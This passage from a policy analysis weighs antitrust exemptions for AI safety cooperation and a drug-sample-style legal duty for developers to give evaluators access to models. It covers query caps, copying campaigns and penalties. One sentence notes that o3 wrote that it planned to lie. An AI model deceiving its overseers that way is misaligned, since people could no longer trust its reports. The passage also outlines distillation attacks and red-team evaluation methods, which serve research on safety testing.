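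A separate clause of the bill lets companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce a listed risk. They must notify the Justice Department beforehand but need not wait for approval, and the notice stays secret. The bill's express ban on price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies only to the clause on information and assistance. A joint delay would still have to meet the strict test of purpose, and the attorney general could seek an injunction if the delay seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

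The bill had not become law by autumn 2026, and its route through Congress was unclear. Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had been folded into the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

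The bill is modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that this law has been extended only temporarily, until December 11, 2026. Companies would be unwise to build a permanent testing programme around a protection that could also lapse.

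### Whether an exemption would entrench incumbents

Critics think the leading developers want an antitrust exemption to protect their position. If the developers could agree to slow down, each could spend less on development without losing ground, and they could favour safety standards that newcomers struggle to meet. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

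Just Security replies that the bill is much narrower than the critics fear. Companies would bear the burden of proof, and anything beyond good-faith work on a listed risk would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law. It adds that the exemption would help smaller developers, which are not members of the Frontier Model Forum and can't afford long legal reviews. The bill's backers include Google, which could gain from it commercially, but also the advocacy group Encode AI, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office.

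The critics are more convincing about joint delays than about testing. A secret agreement to hold back new models could protect the companies' existing products, and officials might struggle to tell whether the stated risk justified it. Two companies that test each other's models do little to keep a third out of the market, unless customers or regulators start to require a rival's approval. Congress could drop the clause on delays and keep the one on information and assistance.

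Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, and many preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies. They were asked about coordinated slowdowns, so they might not oppose an exemption for testing. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute, and it might be enough to reassure companies about ordinary mutual tests. But it would not bind state enforcers or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*.

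## A duty to supply models, drafted on the drug precedent

Antitrust law gives rivals and evaluators little help in getting access to models, so a legislature that wanted them to have it would have to create a duty to supply, as Congress did for drug samples in the CREATES Act of 2019. Some parts of that act would carry over to AI models with small changes, but others depend on facts about drugs that have no counterpart in AI.

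### How the two cases compare

| Point of comparison | Drug samples | AI models | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner withholds | Capsules that patients already take | Seldom ordinary answers; usually unguarded versions, internals and unreleased models | Weakens it |
| Who needs it | A generic company, which cannot sell its copy without testing the original | An evaluator, which cannot do its work otherwise; a rival can sell its own model regardless | Weakens it for rivals |
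| Whether a regulator requires the test | The FDA does | No regulator requires a company to test a rival's model | Weakens it |
| Who benefits | The generic company, then patients who pay less | Mainly the public | Strengthens the case for a duty, weakens the case for private lawsuits |
| Whether the requester can copy the product from the sample | Yes, and Congress wanted it to | Partly, and a safety law would have to prevent it | Weakens it |
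| How fast the product changes | Hardly at all over decades | A new version every few months | Weakens it, because the Act's timetable is too slow |
| Whether the product is on sale | Yes | Released models are; internal ones are not | Strengthens it for released models only |
| Who controls the product after supply | The generic company | The developer, on its own servers | Strengthens it |

A generic drug company can say how many capsules it needs because the FDA has told it what an equivalence study involves. No safety test is required for AI models, and nobody has settled what a sufficient one would involve, so a court would struggle to tell a reasonable request from an excessive one.

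The CREATES Act also leaves enforcement to the requester, which would probably work badly for AI. A generic drug company sues for samples because it expects to earn money from its copy. An evaluator that sued a developer would gain access for one test and might lose future invitations, while most of the benefit would go to other people. A rival can afford to sue but might do so mainly to cause trouble.

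Celgene cited the danger of its drugs as a reason to withhold them, whereas the danger of an AI model is the main reason for asking to test it. This helps the case for a duty to supply models, but sharing a dangerous model still carries risk. Mylan's studies could have hurt its volunteers and laboratory staff, while the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 affected people who had no part in it.

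### Who may ask, and for which models

A duty based on the CREATES Act could define the requester like this:

> A frontier developer or independent evaluator that discloses its owners and holds a current security authorization may request access to a covered model to test it for serious risks.

The main choice is whether to include competitors. They have the skill and computing power to test the model, but they are biased and could copy it. The wording above includes them, but later clauses give them less access than evaluators get.

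The CREATES Act takes a company's word that it is developing a generic drug. AI needs a stricter rule that makes those seeking access disclose their owners, because some companies that copy models already hide who they are. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to it, apparently to collect the exchanges for training. Disclosing owners would be a minor burden for most honest evaluators.

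> The duty covers any frontier model on sale. For independent evaluators, it also covers a model that the developer's staff have used for more than 30 days.

Congress could limit the duty to released models, as the drug statute in effect does. That would be simpler and protect launch plans, but it would leave out the models that evaluators now worry about most. Covering every internal model would overwhelm developers, which train many versions and discard most of them. The 30-day threshold is arbitrary and would miss a model that does harm in its first month of use.

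### What the developer must provide

> The developer must give the tester enough access to run the authorized test on the same version that its customers or staff use, and must not alter the model's answers without telling the tester.

Under the CREATES Act, the requester decides how much of a drug is sufficient, so Amicus had little basis for insisting on two packs when Teva wanted 25. But access to a model varies in depth as well as quantity, and a requester free to choose both would have a strong reason to ask for full access. It would be better for a public body to set the depth of access and let the requester choose the tests.

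Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that such a body could use. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a significantly more capable model. The highest gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information, for instance when a decision to release the model depends on the test results. Rivals would stay at the lowest level and would not receive versions without safeguards.

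The rule against altered answers has no equivalent in the drug statute. It responds to a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies, which recommends that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious copying. A safety test can look like copying, since both may involve sending thousands of similar prompts from a new account. If the developer secretly altered its answers, the tester could publish wrong results.

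Some defences of this kind are already in use. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) cites leaked source code showing that Anthropic's API silently adds invented tool definitions to some Claude Code sessions. A developer could easily exempt authorized testers from such measures, because it would know who they were.

> The developer may charge its public price. For access that it does not sell, it may charge its reasonable costs.

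Price would rarely keep anyone from testing a released model. If an answer costs five cents, a test with 10,000 prompts costs $500, whereas 1,500 Revlimid capsules would have cost Mylan $645,000. Deeper access has no public price and takes up the developer's staff time. Making deeper access free would help nonprofit evaluators but give them less reason to limit their requests. If developers could charge what it costs them, someone would have to check their bills, since an inflated bill can block access.

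### Security authorization and the deadline

A public body must decide within 60 days whether a requester can protect what it receives. The authorization lasts two years and covers later models. The developer must give access within seven days of each request.

Congress would have to choose between authorizing each study, as the FDA does, and authorizing each requester. Reviewing each study would catch dangerous designs, such as a cyber test that leaves the model connected to the internet, but it would also delay every test until an official approved it. A reasonable compromise is to authorize requesters in advance, set standard safety rules for all tests, and review individual plans only when a tester wants a version without safeguards or access to the model's internals.

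The body could be a government agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. A non-profit might hire experts more easily, but an agency could use intelligence about applicants' foreign ownership, which matters more if rivals can apply.

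Covington points out that the CREATES Act leaves a brand company free to supply samples without an authorization. An AI law should give developers the same freedom, because otherwise a slow agency could delay testing that they now allow voluntarily.

The drug statute's waiting periods show why the AI version needs shorter ones. Anthropic's report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 mentions four successive Opus models, numbered 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. If all four came out in those nine months, or 274 days, the average gap between them was at most:

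274 / 3 ≈ 91 days

Under the drug timetable, a tester who needed an authorization and asked for a model on launch day would wait up to 151 days (120 + 31) and receive the model about 60 days after its successor appeared. The table adds 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) for testing, the period the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Step | Drug timetable | Draft, with the tester already authorized |
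|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 120 days | 0 days |
| Delivery | 31 days | 7 days |
| Testing | 28 days | 28 days |
| Results ready | Day 179 | Day 35 |
| Position relative to a successor on day 91 | 88 days late | 56 days early |

On the drug timetable, the results would arrive just before a third model is due, around day 182. That would be too late to influence most customers' choices, though the results would still have some value because customers keep using older models and a new version may share their weaknesses.

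Even a quick lawsuit would use up most of the time the draft saves. Teva dropped its case against Amicus about 52 days after filing. If a tester sued as soon as the seven days ran out and the developer gave in 52 days later, the results would be ready on day 7 + 52 + 28 = 87. The public body should therefore be able to order access within days and let the developer appeal afterwards.

### Limits on copying

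> The tester may use the answers only to assess risk and to correct safety faults in its own models. It may not train a model on them. It must stay within an agreed number of queries and delete the answers once the public body has a sealed record.

A rival benefits commercially if it is allowed to correct its own faults. But banning such corrections would be hard to enforce, because researchers cannot forget what they have learned, and would lose part of the safety gain. The ban on training is easier to define. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had treated distillation as a breach of their terms of service. Courts probably would not enforce all of those terms, so a statutory ban would give developers a firmer claim.

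The sealed record preserves the evidence in case the developer disputes the findings. But the public body would then hold material that thieves might want, particularly from tests involving weapons.

The query limit looks simple to set. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training frontier models, describes a safety evaluation with 11,167 prompts per model. Another Chinese-language test, in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), uses 9,415. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three attempts at each. For the larger evaluation, this makes:

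11,167 × 3 = 33,501 queries

Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about 4,500 times as many as the evaluation used. A cap of 50,000 exchanges would allow the evaluation and prevent copying on anything near Alibaba's alleged scale. But it would not separate other tests from smaller copying efforts as clearly.

| Activity | Number of queries or prompts |
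|---|---|
| Distillation experiment by Libon and colleagues | 5,231 |
| Distillation experiment in *DistillGuard* | 10,000 |
| Safety evaluation, three attempts per prompt | 33,501 |
| Possible cap | 50,000 |
| Search for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers | About 139,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign, disclosed in February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Safety evaluation, 20 attempts per prompt | 223,340 |
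| Xiaomi's campaign | More than 400,000 |
| Alibaba's campaign | More than 151 million |

Thorough tests can exceed the cap. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) runs each prompt 20 to 100 times, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allow. Rare harms are also hard to test for. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model causes harm once in 100,000 answers or once in 200,000. By a formula in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), about 139,000 answers without any harm would halve the odds of the higher rate. That is modest evidence, and gathering it would take nearly as many queries as DeepSeek made.

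Copying can also stay below the cap. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained one model on another's answers to 10,000 prompts, and Libon and colleagues used 5,231 maths problems. These experiments used small models, so they do not show that anyone could copy Claude with so little data. But Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

A cap on total queries therefore helps against bulk copying, but other limits are needed too. Libon and colleagues argue that the number of distinct prompts and the channels open to the user also matter. The public body could approve topics in advance, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) found that copiers concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. This would work well for questions about weapons or self-harm, but less well for sabotage tests, in which the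 model has to write code or do research and so produces the kind of answers a copier wants.

Rivals could have a small allowance and evaluators a larger one. Kaur's calculations suggest that a small allowance can still be useful to a skilled tester. If an attack succeeds nine times in ten on an unsafe model and one time in ten on a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 standard prompts looking for a one-in-1,000 harm.

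Congress would also have to decide whether rivals may see a model's written reasoning. Of the nine defences against copying that Jiang tested, only removing the reasoning clearly weakened the copy. It did so only in mathematics, where the copy's score fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, and not in coding. Withholding reasoning would protect some abilities from being copied, but it would also stop rivals from seeing when a model writes that it plans to lie, as o3 did in 2025.

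### Publication and liability

> The tester may publish its findings 30 days after giving them to the developer. The public body decides disputes over redactions.

If Congress left publication to contracts, developers would keep the control over it that evaluators have been trying to negotiate away. But testers who published immediately might spread a working attack before the developer had fixed the weakness. A 30-day delay would allow publication on day 65 of the timetable above, which is 26 days before the next model. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, and they could do so during the delay.

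Competitors' access needs a further condition because they benefit when a rival's model does badly. They could be required to run the same test on their own model and publish both results. That would discourage a company from publicizing a weakness its own model shares, although it could still choose tests on which it expected to do well. An independent evaluator should repeat any test whose result is serious enough to delay a release.

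The developer is not liable for harm a tester causes by ignoring the agreed safeguards, and it may not sue a tester that stays within its authorization. Outsiders may still sue whoever harmed them.

The protection for developers closely follows the CREATES Act. Congress could also protect testers from outsiders' claims, which would bring in more small evaluators but leave the victims of a careless test without compensation. Alternatively, it could require testers to carry insurance. The public body should check that insurance once, during authorization, so that a developer cannot keep asking about it as Celgene did.

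### Defences and penalty

> The developer has a defence if it has withdrawn the model from all use, if it made a timely offer on the required terms, or if the tester can already run the test through an ordinary account.

The defence for ordinary accounts corresponds to the drug statute's defence for companies that sell through unrestricted distributors. A developer would lose this defence if its terms banned benchmarking or attempts to bypass safeguards.

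A harder choice is whether to add a defence for suspected copying. A developer should not have to keep serving a company it has caught training on its model's answers. But suspicion is easy to claim, and a developer might use it to stall. The developer could be allowed to suspend access at once if it gives its evidence to the public body within three days.

> A developer that refuses without a defence pays a daily fine to the government, set as a share of its worldwide revenue.

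The CREATES Act instead lets a court award the requester up to the product's revenue during the delay. If a model earned $20 million a day and its developer delayed access for 30 days, the same formula would allow an award of up to $600 million, possibly to a rival that had lost almost nothing. Rivals would then have a reason to send requests hoping the developer would mishandle them.

For an unreleased model with no sales, the drug formula sets the maximum payment at zero. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day would apply whether or not the model had been released, but 30 days of it would cost this developer only a day and a half of the model's revenue. A penalty set as a share of the whole company's revenue would avoid both problems. If it went to the government, competitors and evaluators would have no incentive to make opportunistic requests, but officials would have to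 be willing to collect it.

### Three requests under the draft

*A rival asks for a released model.* The draft would have helped with the dispute over Claude in August 2025. OpenAI could have obtained an authorization and a separate testing account for its questions about self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic could have closed the accounts that OpenAI used to compare coding and creative writing, without anyone having to decide whether all of OpenAI's testing counted as building a competing product.

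The separation would be less clear in practice, because Anthropic could not tell whether OpenAI later trained a model on the answers, and OpenAI could use what it learned in other work. The benefit would also be modest, since other customers and evaluators can put the same questions to Claude. The draft would work fairly well for this request, which is the least necessary one.

Suppose METR, an independent evaluator, asks to test an internal model with its safeguards removed, four weeks before launch. The CREATES Act's terms would be almost useless because the model is not on sale, so it has no list price and no revenue on which to base a penalty. The developer might also rely on a version of the Act's defence for companies that are not marketing the product.

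The draft replaces those terms, but METR cannot request a model it does not know exists. Developers would have to tell the public body when an internal model passed the 30-day mark, and the body would have to alert authorized evaluators in confidence. The tested version might also differ from the final one, because developers keep changing a model in the weeks before release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold, so a substantial change should entitle the evaluator to test again.

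The developer's limited capacity is a more serious difficulty. A drug company can supply another generic company by shipping another box of capsules, but ten evaluators might each want four weeks and the help of the developer's engineers. The public body would have to choose two or three, so evaluators would only have a right to apply for access. The law also cannot make staff speak openly, so an unwelcome evaluator might learn less from interviews than METR did as a guest at Anthropic.

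A Chinese developer that asked for access to a US rival's model would probably fail to get an authorization, and US policy is moving towards punishing Chinese companies for copying models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee approved a bill in April 2026 that would create a public list of companies responsible for model extraction and provide for sanctions against them. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

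Refusing access does not keep determined copiers out. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Some Chinese companies are also lawful customers. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 蕃新聞's summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic does not sell to such subsidiaries, and a duty to supply should leave developers free to decide whether to do so.

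A rival from an allied country is a harder case. The French developer Mistral might qualify for an authorization but could still face sanctions under the *BLADE Act* (2026), a bill that the U.S. Senate referred to its banking committee in August. The bill would impose sanctions on any foreign company, whatever its country, that extracts a closed American model's abilities, in breach of its terms, to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume of queries or from their timing relative to another model's development.

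If a Mistral team tested Claude shortly before launching its own model, then used the results to improve that model, it might therefore attract suspicion. The bill exempts training activities within "a permitted exception" but does not specify whether a legal right to test would count, so the two laws would need to refer to each other. Congress might also want to limit the right to companies from countries that give American developers the same access.

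### Three alternatives

| Option | Reaches unreleased models | Risk of copying | Consequence of refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | For evaluators | Highest, because it includes rivals | Daily fine | Rivals can misuse it |
| Duty to independent evaluators only | Yes | Low | Daily fine | Few qualified evaluators |
| Testing by government | Yes | Low, though the state could misuse access | Fine or ban on release | Limited staff and possible secrecy |
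| Safe harbour without a duty to supply | No | Moderate, if copiers pose as researchers | None | No help when a developer withholds a model |

Limiting the duty to independent evaluators would remove the most awkward parts of the draft. Congress would not need to set a special query allowance for rivals, make them publish tests of their own models, or decide how to treat foreign rivals. Testing would lose the rivals' computing power and some of their expertise, though rivals could still contribute their tests through an evaluator. Each developer would still face too many evaluators.

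Government testing, which the EU has already chosen, suits risks that involve classified knowledge. A government tester can also insist on access without worrying about future business. But the public may learn little from classified tests, and a government cannot easily compel a foreign developer whose own government objects, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

A public body could test models for the most dangerous abilities, while private evaluators examined how models behave and published more of what they found. The same body could authorize the evaluators and receive their results, so the developer would not have to negotiate security rules with each of them.

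A safe harbour would be the quickest and cheapest of the three to introduce. But it would not have helped someone who wanted to test Mythos, because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale.

Copiers might also try to use a safe harbour as cover. Anthropic says that security research programmes are among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, and Jiang points out that a developer cannot tell a single copying query from a legitimate one. Somebody would therefore have to vet the researchers. A body that could do this reliably could also do much of the authorization required by a duty to give independent evaluators access.
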